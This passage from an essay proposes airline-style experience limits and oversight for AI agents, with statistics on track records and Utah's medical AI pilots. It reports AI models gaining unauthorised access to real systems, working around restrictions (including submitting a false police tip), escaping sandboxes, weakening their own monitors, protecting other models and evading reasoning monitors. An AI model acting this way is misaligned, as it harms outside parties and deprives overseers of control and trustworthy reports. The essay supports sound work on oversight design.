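| Can someone undo the action? | How long the last trial restore took, and what it failed to recover | The backup system |
| How many people does it affect? | The number of accounts changed or messages sent | The database or mail server, before the action takes effect |
| Is the system live or a test? | A label that the agent cannot change | The team that runs the system |
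| Can the agent reach the internet? | The result of a connection attempt from inside the environment | A check before each run |

For an AI agent, high minimums would then be a margin between the hardest conditions it has handled in tests and the hardest it may attempt in real work. An agent that has reliably changed 10,000 records at a time in a test database might start with a limit of 1,000 in a live one. A ratio makes more sense than a fixed difference, because these jobs range from a handful of records to billions. The factor of ten would be about as arbitrary as the FAA's extra 100 feet, but anyone could check whether the company had applied it.

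The published safety policies of AI companies mostly address a different risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires more safeguards as a model becomes more capable of causing severe harm, and bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a group that evaluates AI models, lists similar commitments across the industry, including conditions for halting development. OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026. Its vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, said the new requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*.

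These thresholds restrict a model because of its capabilities, whereas high minimums apply to a captain who may not yet do some things well. An agent too weak to attack a power grid can still ruin a customer database, so it would need airline-style limits even if it never came near a capability threshold.

Limits for agents could also combine the way landing minimums do. The company would set one limit for the task, one for the safeguards in place and one for the agent's record, and apply the strictest, so even an experienced agent would have to wait if the backups had failed.

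Proposals for autonomy levels usually leave out such conditions. In 2025, Kevin Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington proposed five levels named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The scale is useful for describing how closely a person is involved, but the right level can change within an hour, as the agent moves from a test copy to the live system. The standard for self-driving cars addresses this by pairing the level with a description of the roads, speeds and weather in which the car may drive itself.

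### Why someone else must take the reading

Airline crews need a visibility report from an approved source. The case for a similar rule is stronger for AI agents, because several have been wrong about where they were.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside partner that built the tests had mistakenly connected it to the open internet.

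A test environment is as safe as a flight simulator only if it is isolated from real systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) suggests that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real because they had started out believing the systems were not. Anthropic now asks partners to check the isolation before every evaluation, and wants them to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet can turn out to be false.

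Better information might not have been enough. Anthropic's researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, then let it continue. The model still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Still, the result suggests that an outside system should enforce the limit as well as measure the conditions.

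The outside measurement can also be wrong. Anthropic first looked for incidents in about 141,000 records of tests where it thought Claude could have had internet access. That search missed a set of records that included the fourth case, and the company then widened the search to about 481 million records.

OpenAI's experience shows how much it matters to act quickly once monitoring detects a problem. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. A central control can also cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and does so by default if the control fails.

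### Systems closed to new agents

The equivalent of special airports would be a list of systems that a new agent may not enter, however simple the task. Systems that handle backups, payments and access permissions are obvious candidates. The company could open one of these systems to an agent once the agent had worked in it, supervised by someone who knew the system well.

Restricting access is probably the airline limit that companies already apply most widely, since it is ordinary computer security. The software developer Willison (2026) passes on advice to run unattended coding agents in isolation, restrict their outgoing connections and keep passwords and access keys away from them. Anthropic has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to customer data or to the files that make up its models. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic unless someone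 has allowed it.

A new agent would also be barred from editing the systems that monitor it, since it could otherwise change what they report about it. In an October 2026 incident report, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

Even experienced agents may be barred from some decisions. People at OpenAI still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026).

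### Should one new agent check another?

Applied to agents, the pairing rule would mean that an unproven agent could not have another unproven agent as its only check.

In tests, AI models have given each other false or biased help. In case studies Anthropic published in July 2026, models acted against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or trying to influence an evaluation. An agent that mislabels the record of another agent's work would be worse than no checker, because people would trust its labels.

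A complete ban on AI checkers would be unworkable. When Anthropic searched 481 million of its records, an automatic scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A person working full time, at one record a minute, would need about 75 years to review that many. The pairing rule is more practical because it requires only one of the pair to have a track record.

A good record may not be enough if the agents are too similar. In the two supervised crashes, a third pilot with the same training did not catch what the other two missed, and two copies of one model are far more alike than any two pilots. A sensible rule would also require the checker to have different training, or to be a simple program that compares the number of records with a limit.

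Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule of this kind. OpenAI does want people to check each other's work independently when it plans a major training run. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜 on the company's guidelines, a member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

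### An example: from a test database to a live one

Suppose an online shop has an agent that finds customers with two accounts and merges the accounts. It has worked for weeks on a test database of 20,000 invented customers, correctly merging up to 10,000 records a day. The shop now wants to use it on the live database of two million real customers.

The same task is riskier in the live database than in the test one. If the agent spoils the test database, someone can load a fresh copy. Restoring last night's backup of the live one would also erase today's orders. Merging two live accounts may trigger an email to the customer, which can't be undone. The live data also contains cases that the test data's creator didn't anticipate, such as a father and son who share a name and address.

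With a margin of ten, the agent may merge at most 1,000 records a day, including up to 100 on its own. All figures here are illustrative.

| Action on the live database | At the start |
|---|---|
| Read records with payment details hidden | Allowed |
| Try out a merge on a fresh, isolated copy | Allowed |
| Merge up to 100 records a day, with a tested way to undo it | Allowed |
| Merge 101 to 1,000 records a day | Needs approval |
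| Make a change that sends messages to customers | Needs approval |
| Merge more than 1,000 records a day | Barred |
| Delete records permanently or change the structure of the database | Barred |
| Touch the backups, the activity logs or its own permissions | Barred |

The limits apply to the day's total, so the agent can't get round them by splitting a large job into small ones. Its account lacks permission for the barred actions, so the agent can't take them even if it misreads its instructions.

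On the first Monday, the agent finds 640 records to merge. A separate program runs the merge on a fresh copy of the database, counts the records changed and checks whether the merge would send any emails. An employee sees the count, the time a restore would take and a sample of the proposed merges. The sample includes the father and son, so the employee rejects the merge and asks for a rule that compares dates of birth. When the agent later runs an approved merge on the live database, the program counts again and cancels the merge if the number differs from the one the employee saw.

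On Tuesday the agent has only 12 records to merge, which it could normally do alone. But the overnight backup failed, so a mistake might not be reversible. The merge has to wait, just as a new captain may have to divert the day after landing without trouble.

The agent also needs somewhere to divert to. Nobody counts a flight as a failure because it went to its alternate airport, but agents often have no equivalent. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company grouped recent cases under four headings:

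- using a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting at data that required an access token or a fee;
- working around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

In most of these cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the restriction when it should have stopped, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the report. For example, when a practice form wouldn't open, Claude went to the real one. One form it submitted gave a police department an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it had checked its safeguards. It thought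 that stating more clearly what was off limits might have prevented some of the cases.

For the shop, this means telling the agent that a list of proposed merges is an acceptable result. If the agent can complete its task only by merging records, a failed backup gives it a reason to look for another way to merge them.

The agent should have no emergency authority at first. Captains need it because doing nothing in the air can be fatal and nobody on the ground can take over. The shop's agent can instead stop, undo an unfinished merge and alert someone. A few agents, such as one that balances an electricity grid, might not be able to stop safely. A company should not start a new agent on such work.

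### Can anyone measure digital risk like visibility?

Fog is the same for every crew, and a sensor can measure it. No comparable instrument measures the risk of a digital change, and the size of the change is a poor guide. A one-line change to a program can bring down a service that millions of people use, while a change to 10,000 records may be harmless.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) proposed using structured, evidence-based arguments to show that a training run is safe enough to continue. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. OpenAI wrote that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

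Airline minimums don't measure the full risk of a landing either. Visibility doesn't reflect how tired the crew are or whether the captain understands the autothrottle. Regulators chose it because it matters and people can agree on the number. For an AI agent, the number of accounts affected or whether a trial restore succeeded has the same advantages.

The measurements work badly when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode that chooses and runs tools without asking. *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, an article from the technology news site TNW, describes a series of small steps, each defensible, and notes that "Nobody approved the chain." Daily totals help with actions that add up, such as merges. For other combinations, a monitor has to look at the whole sequence, as OpenAI's now does for long tasks.

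Some risks will still be impossible to measure usefully. A company can count the emails an agent sends but can't easily measure how misleading they are. It can test new code, but a hidden flaw may not show for a year. The cautious course is to assume that an unmeasured risk is over the limit and require approval. That would be expensive in software development, where much of the work carries such risks, so companies will probably make exceptions for code that runs only in a test environment.

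### What if approval becomes a habit?

Coding agents have long had permission settings. A user can typically let some commands run freely, require approval for others and block the rest. But someone has to answer the requests. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and needs approval for a quarter of them, its user gets a request about every five minutes of an eight-hour day. With ten agents, a request arrives about every 30 seconds, and few people would read them all carefully.

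Even specialists sometimes dismiss warnings they should act on. Anthropic uses automatic monitors to find flawed training environments, and human reviewers decide what to do about each one. Anthropic found that the reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening the grounds for dismissing a warning.

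AI companies have responded partly by asking people for approval less often. Claude Code's automatic mode has been the default since mid-August 2026, according to TNW. OpenAI normally requires employees who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, which assesses potentially dangerous actions and refers them back to the user. Anthropic either isolates its own most autonomous agents or applies an automatic filter to them.

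Limits based on conditions can reduce the number of requests too. In the database example, the agent doesn't ask for approval to work on the isolated copy or to merge a few records that someone can restore. It doesn't ask about barred actions either, because approval isn't available. The employee might see two or three requests a day, each with a count and a sample. High minimums work similarly. A new captain doesn't ask for permission to land in half a mile of visibility, because the minimums already forbid it.

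A company can also test whether its approvers are paying attention by occasionally inserting a request they should refuse, as airport security does when it adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags. If employees approve a request to merge a father's record with his son's, the company should lower the agent's limits until it has fixed the approval process, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

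## What would count as experience for an AI agent?

A captain's first 100 hours in command of an aircraft type make the captain more familiar with it, which is why the FAA set the limit. Those hours also give the airline a little evidence of how well the captain flies. An AI agent's first 100 tasks may provide only that kind of evidence, because many agents start every task in the same state and are no more familiar with the work after 100 tasks than after one. And 100 tasks are far too few to show that an agent rarely fails.

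### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose an agent has the same probability, p, of failing each task, regardless of how it did on the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a failure rate if an agent with that rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of completing all n tasks without failing. The highest rate they can't rule out, called the 95 percent upper bound, is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

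| Tasks completed without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the agent fails once, its earlier tasks still count, but the bound rises to about 4.7/n. The agent would then need about 47,000 tasks in total to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

By this standard, a captain's 100 hours provide almost no evidence about accident risk. If each flight lasts two hours, that is 50 flights, and 50 safe flights can't rule out a crash rate of up to 6 percent per flight. Showing a rate below one in a million would take three million safe flights, or 8,000 years at 750 hours a year. Airlines can trust new captains much sooner because thousands of others have passed similar training and flown safely. A new AI model has no such group. Its predecessors are the nearest equivalent,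 but a new model may behave differently. OpenAI's model for long tasks escaped its isolated environment where earlier models had tended to stop.

How many tasks an agent needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 3 percent failure rate may be acceptable if someone can undo each mistake in a minute, but not if the agent deletes records permanently. The online shop's agent, merging 100 customer records a day on its own, would need 300 days to reach 30,000, but could do it in 30 days if it were approved to merge 1,000 a day.

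### Can an agent learn the job?

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and they normally stay fixed while it works. If nothing else carries over between tasks, the agent doesn't improve with practice. An early period of restricted work can still make using the agent safer, because the people around it learn which tasks it gets wrong, rewrite its instructions and add checks.

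Some agents keep notes on their past work or search records of it. The shop's agent could note that a father and son had the same name and address, and look for similar cases later. This is closer to a pilot's familiarity with an aircraft. The company can measure how much the notes help by giving the agent the same new tasks with and without them, a comparison an airline can't make with a captain's past flying hours.

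But memory makes the agent's record harder to interpret. An agent with notes from 5,000 tasks is no longer quite the agent that did the first one, so its early results are weaker evidence of how it performs now. One wrong note, such as a rule that people at the same address are the same person, could spoil every later merge. An outsider could also plant a false note in a document the agent reads. The company would need to review changes to the notes much as it reviews changes to a program, and keep old copies that it can restore.

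### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a pilot program in Utah in which an AI system issues patients' first prescriptions for acne. The program is structured much like an airline career, with close supervision followed by independent work and occasional checks. The table is based on ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company's plan.

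| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | None stated |

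To move up a stage, the system must meet targets that include 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The state must also approve the move in writing.

With one decision per patient, a system passes only if physicians disagree with at most five of its first 100 decisions. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 10 percent has only about a 6 percent chance of passing. But one with a rate of 5 percent, which exactly meets the standard, has about a 38 percent chance of failing. A hundred cases are enough to stop most poor systems, but too few to distinguish an adequate system from a slightly inadequate one.

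The adverse-event target reveals little about the system in the first stage, since two physicians have already approved every prescription. It becomes a real test of the system once prescriptions go straight to patients. If the second stage covers the 101st to the 500th patient, 400 patients without a serious event could not rule out a rate of up to 0.75 percent, or 1 in 133. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have a 98 percent chance of failing, but a system that harmed one in 1,000 would pass about two times in three.

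The count therefore can't show that the system is safe enough for, say, 50,000 patients. Much of the protection comes from the choice of task. The AI can select only from a short list of topical treatments (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). Physicians knew long before the pilot that serious harm from an acne cream should be rare, whoever prescribes it. The same thresholds would be much too low for an AI that prescribed blood thinners.

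Monthly sampling is weakest against mistakes that patients don't notice. A patient who has rosacea but receives an acne cream may conclude that the cream doesn't work. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them contained such a mistake, the sample would include it one month in ten, on average.

Utah's earlier pilot program with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions, requires more cases to be checked. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, then about 10 percent at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Even if they find no errors in the first 250, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2 percent. Counting each class separately is probably more valuable than checking more cases, because skill at renewing blood pressure tablets may not carry over to diabetes drugs.

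### What does a human reviewer need?

In November 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted a draft law that defines "meaningful review" of medical AI. As Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains, a licensed provider must evaluate the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches them, and have the authority to change or reject it. The draft also lists five things that don't count:

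- looking at some cases and letting the rest through;
- looking at a case once the patient already has the result;
- verifying nothing more than that the software worked or the paperwork was filled in;
- treating a clinician's silence as approval;
- relying on a clinician who is overloaded, rushed or poorly informed.

By this definition, Nolla's physicians provide meaningful review only in the first stage. The draft would allow the later stages only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Nolla already has.

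A check pilot's supervision would not qualify either, because the trainee's landing goes ahead unless the check pilot intervenes. Airlines have to work this way because an aircraft can't stop in the air while the check pilot decides. A prescription or a database change usually can wait for a decision, so companies can supervise a new agent more strictly than airlines supervise a new pilot. The supervisor would also be spared the split-second decision that the captains near Amsterdam and at San Francisco made too late.

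Staying in the first stage costs money. If each review takes five minutes and a physician's time costs $120 an hour, two reviews cost $20, about the price of four months on Nolla's cheapest subscription. This gives a company a strong reason to leave that stage as soon as it can, or to hurry the reviewers.

A hurried reviewer also weakens the record. If the reviewer catches a share d of the agent's errors and finds none in n tasks, the upper bound on the agent's error rate is about 3/(n × d). With 300 tasks, that is 1 percent for a perfect reviewer and 2 percent for one who misses half the errors. Two physicians who each catch 80 percent of errors would together catch 96 percent if their misses were independent, but the second would add nothing if they always missed the same errors.

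Reviewers therefore need enough skill to do the task themselves, and preferably a chance to form their own view before seeing the agent's answer. Jurors may also expect reviewers to form their own view first. In an experiment that Nonalgorithmic describes, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who read a scan only after an AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The experiment measured blame rather than accuracy, but the participants' concern was sensible.

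If an agent takes many steps, the reviewer also needs a way to stop it partway through and time to understand what it has already done. Stopping it halfway through a merge could leave the database in a worse state than letting it finish, so being able to stop it is much more useful if the company has also tested how to undo unfinished work.

### How oversight changes as users gain experience

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), which covers millions of interactions with its models and with Claude Code. Blockchain News reports these figures:

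| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent acts without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40%, after 750 sessions |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | About 5% | About 9% |

Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in, instead of approving each action in advance. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* adds that they interrupt more often when something looks unusual. This may be a better use of their attention than answering every request, since Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93 percent of requests anyway. But they may also interrupt more because they no longer catch mistakes beforehand, or because they give the agent harder work.

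The figures have other possible explanations. People who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic also notes that Claude Code's default settings at the time required approval for every action, so some users may simply have changed a setting that annoyed them.

Airlines end close supervision once a new pilot has enough hours, but in Anthropic's data, supervision of an agent loosens as the user gains experience, even if the model was released last week. According to Blockchain News, the time that agents spent working on their own rose smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only reason, that time would likely have jumped with new releases, so the steady rise probably also reflects users' growing trust. A user who has seen no disaster in 750 sessions can put the rate below about 0.4 percent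 per session, but only if the model and the work have stayed much the same.

Anthropic thinks users give its models less freedom than the models can handle. It compared how long agents worked in practice with METR's estimate that a Claude model could do tasks that take a person about five hours. However, that estimate assumes a success rate of only 50%.

### Why 50 percent success is not enough

METR's "time horizon" for a model is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that METR expects the model to complete at a given rate, usually 50 percent. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour. A model with a 27-hour horizon would still fail about half of the 27-hour tasks.

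In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) warned that a 50 percent horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can hand over all shorter tasks. Some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98 percent, because failures are serious and hard to spot.

The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. For GPT-5, released in 2025, it was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Even an 80 percent success rate would be very poor for an agent working alone on a customer database.

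METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. It estimates that measuring one would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, which matches the 3/n rule for a 1 percent failure rate. The tasks and their scoring would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a flawless model would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would come out as zero. A company counting its agent's failures has the same problem if its checks are wrong more often than the agent is.

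An agent with a 50 percent success rate can still be consistent on individual tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that could tell these groups apart in advance could safely hand over the tasks the agent always gets right. Repeating one of those tasks 100 times would give almost no evidence about how the agent would do on the others.

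Models also do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

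*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of AI time horizons, meaning the length of task a system can complete with 80 percent success. Estimates based on METR's tests were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its own staff's work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on converting scores from one index to another, but gaps this large are a good reason to collect an agent's record on the actual job.

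### Do easy tasks inflate the record?

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks without a failure, and 900 of them were easy. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3 percent across all the tasks, but 3 percent for the 100 hard ones. If the company then gives the agent mostly hard tasks, the overall figure is about ten times too low. A manager who wants the agent approved quickly could choose easy tasks on purpose. Airlines have a milder version of this problem when captains fly their first 100 hours in clear desert weather.

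A company can deal with this by keeping a separate count for each kind of task, as Doctronic's pilot does for each class of drugs. It has to define the groups of tasks before it sees the results, because otherwise it could redraw them to leave out failures. This approach takes longer, since a company with ten groups needs ten clean records.

Easy tasks can distort more careful measurements too. METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, and found that the curve was very sensitive to performance on very easy tasks (METR, 2026). This sensitivity tended to lengthen the estimated 50 percent horizon and shorten the 80 percent one.

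### A thousand copies with the same fault

AI agents can build up large task counts quickly because they can be copied. If 1,000 copies of an agent each do 30 tasks, they complete 30,000 in total, perhaps in a single day. Combining their records also makes more sense than combining those of 1,000 pilots, because the copies are all the same model, while one captain's safe flying is little evidence that another captain flies safely.

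The tasks may still be too alike to count as independent. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number in each batch and r measures how strongly results within a batch are correlated. If 30,000 tasks come in 300 batches of 100, and r is 0.1, they count as only about 2,750 independent tasks. The upper bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. Thirty thousand tasks from one day could count for far less, because none of them would show what happens at the end of the month or after a supplier changes its file format.

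Shared faults also make failures bigger, because a model that misunderstands something could make the same mistake for every customer at once, while a captain who misunderstands the autothrottle can crash one aircraft. This is a difference of degree, since other Asiana pilots shared the trainee's misunderstanding.

One big advantage of copies is that a company can correct them all at once, whereas an airline has to teach its other pilots what one learned from a mistake. The company can also run ten copies for a week before it runs 1,000, and stop them all when one fails in a new way. A captain's record lifts limits only for that captain, but an agent's record could lift limits for its copies in steps, including the limit on how many can run.

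### Does an update void the record?

If every change to an agent reset its experience count to zero, an agent updated monthly might never reach the required total, and the company would have a reason to delay security fixes. If no change reset the count, a completely new model could inherit an old model's record just by keeping its name. Airline captains must start again on a new aircraft type, but the rules can give them credit for experience on closely related aircraft.

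Companies have a better option than airlines because they can rerun old tasks with the new version in an isolated copy of the system. Suppose the new version gives the same answer on 29,400 of 30,000 past tasks. People then need to examine only the other 600. If they find no harmful change, the new version has a clean record on the same tasks, and the company could reasonably give it most of the old version's authority after a short period under stricter limits.

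This kind of replay doesn't show how a customer or a live system would have responded to a different action. The developer may also have used the old tasks to train the new version, in which case good results on them prove little. An update to the agent's instructions, tools or notes can matter as much as a new model, so the company would have to replay tasks after those changes too.

None of this works unless the company knows which version of the agent it is running. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to record the version of every AI tool they use, according to Nonalgorithmic. If an agent runs on another company's model, knowing the version would probably require a contract that bars unannounced changes to that model.

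### Can a model recognise a test?

A test record is worth less if the agent recognizes that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a document on the model's abilities and risks, reported more signs than before that the model recognized when OpenAI was evaluating it. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

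A model's ability to recognise a test doesn't prove that it behaves differently in one. Pilots always know when an examiner is watching, but their checks are still useful because they mainly measure ability, which is hard to fake. With an agent, the worry is often whether it will stay within its limits when nobody is looking, and 30,000 clean tests could be worthless as evidence of that if the agent recognised them as tests.

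One good way to assess an agent is to build its record from real work and review cases at random, without telling the agent which. Another is to read its reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR warned that the approach would need considerable work as models improved, and the results for GPT-6.2 Astra suggest it was right.

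Models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Claude did when it attacked real systems that it had been told were simulations. Even a long clean record therefore doesn't justify removing the outside controls on an agent's most dangerous permissions.

### Who decides that an agent is ready?

The company that builds an agent knows the most about it and has the most to gain from approving it. An outside evaluator has less to gain but depends on the company for access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but kept the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had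 relied on the removed evidence.

Readers of such an assessment have to trust the evaluator. That may be unavoidable when it covers how a company does its research. But an agent's record of tasks, failures and corrections by reviewers reveals little about how the company built the model, so there is a much weaker case for keeping it secret.

Utah's AI office can't approve a pilot program alone. The agency that regulates the activity must take part, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state also brought in outside evaluators.

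Even so, those judging the Doctronic pilot program disagreed about it. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the program, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter making that recommendation, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) followed a day later. The program was still running in December. Each side has some stake in the outcome, because the state AI office's duties include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and physicians may lose work to a system that prescribes for a few dollars.

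Whoever judges an agent's experience will face pressure to shorten the required count if the agent looks good. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the contract for Nolla's pilot, lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement. Nolla can't change its plan alone, because the AI office, the licensing division and the company must all sign any amendment. But the contract lets the office release Nolla in writing from its general obligations, which include following the plan's safeguards. It is unclear whether the office could use that power to shorten a stage.

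If each company's reviewers could decide that 40 clean tasks were as good as 100, agents would get the same uneven waivers that the FAA ended for captains in 1961. Reviewers should be free to demand more evidence from a particular agent, but they should accept less only if the requirement is changed for every agent doing that kind of work and the change is published with its reasons and data.
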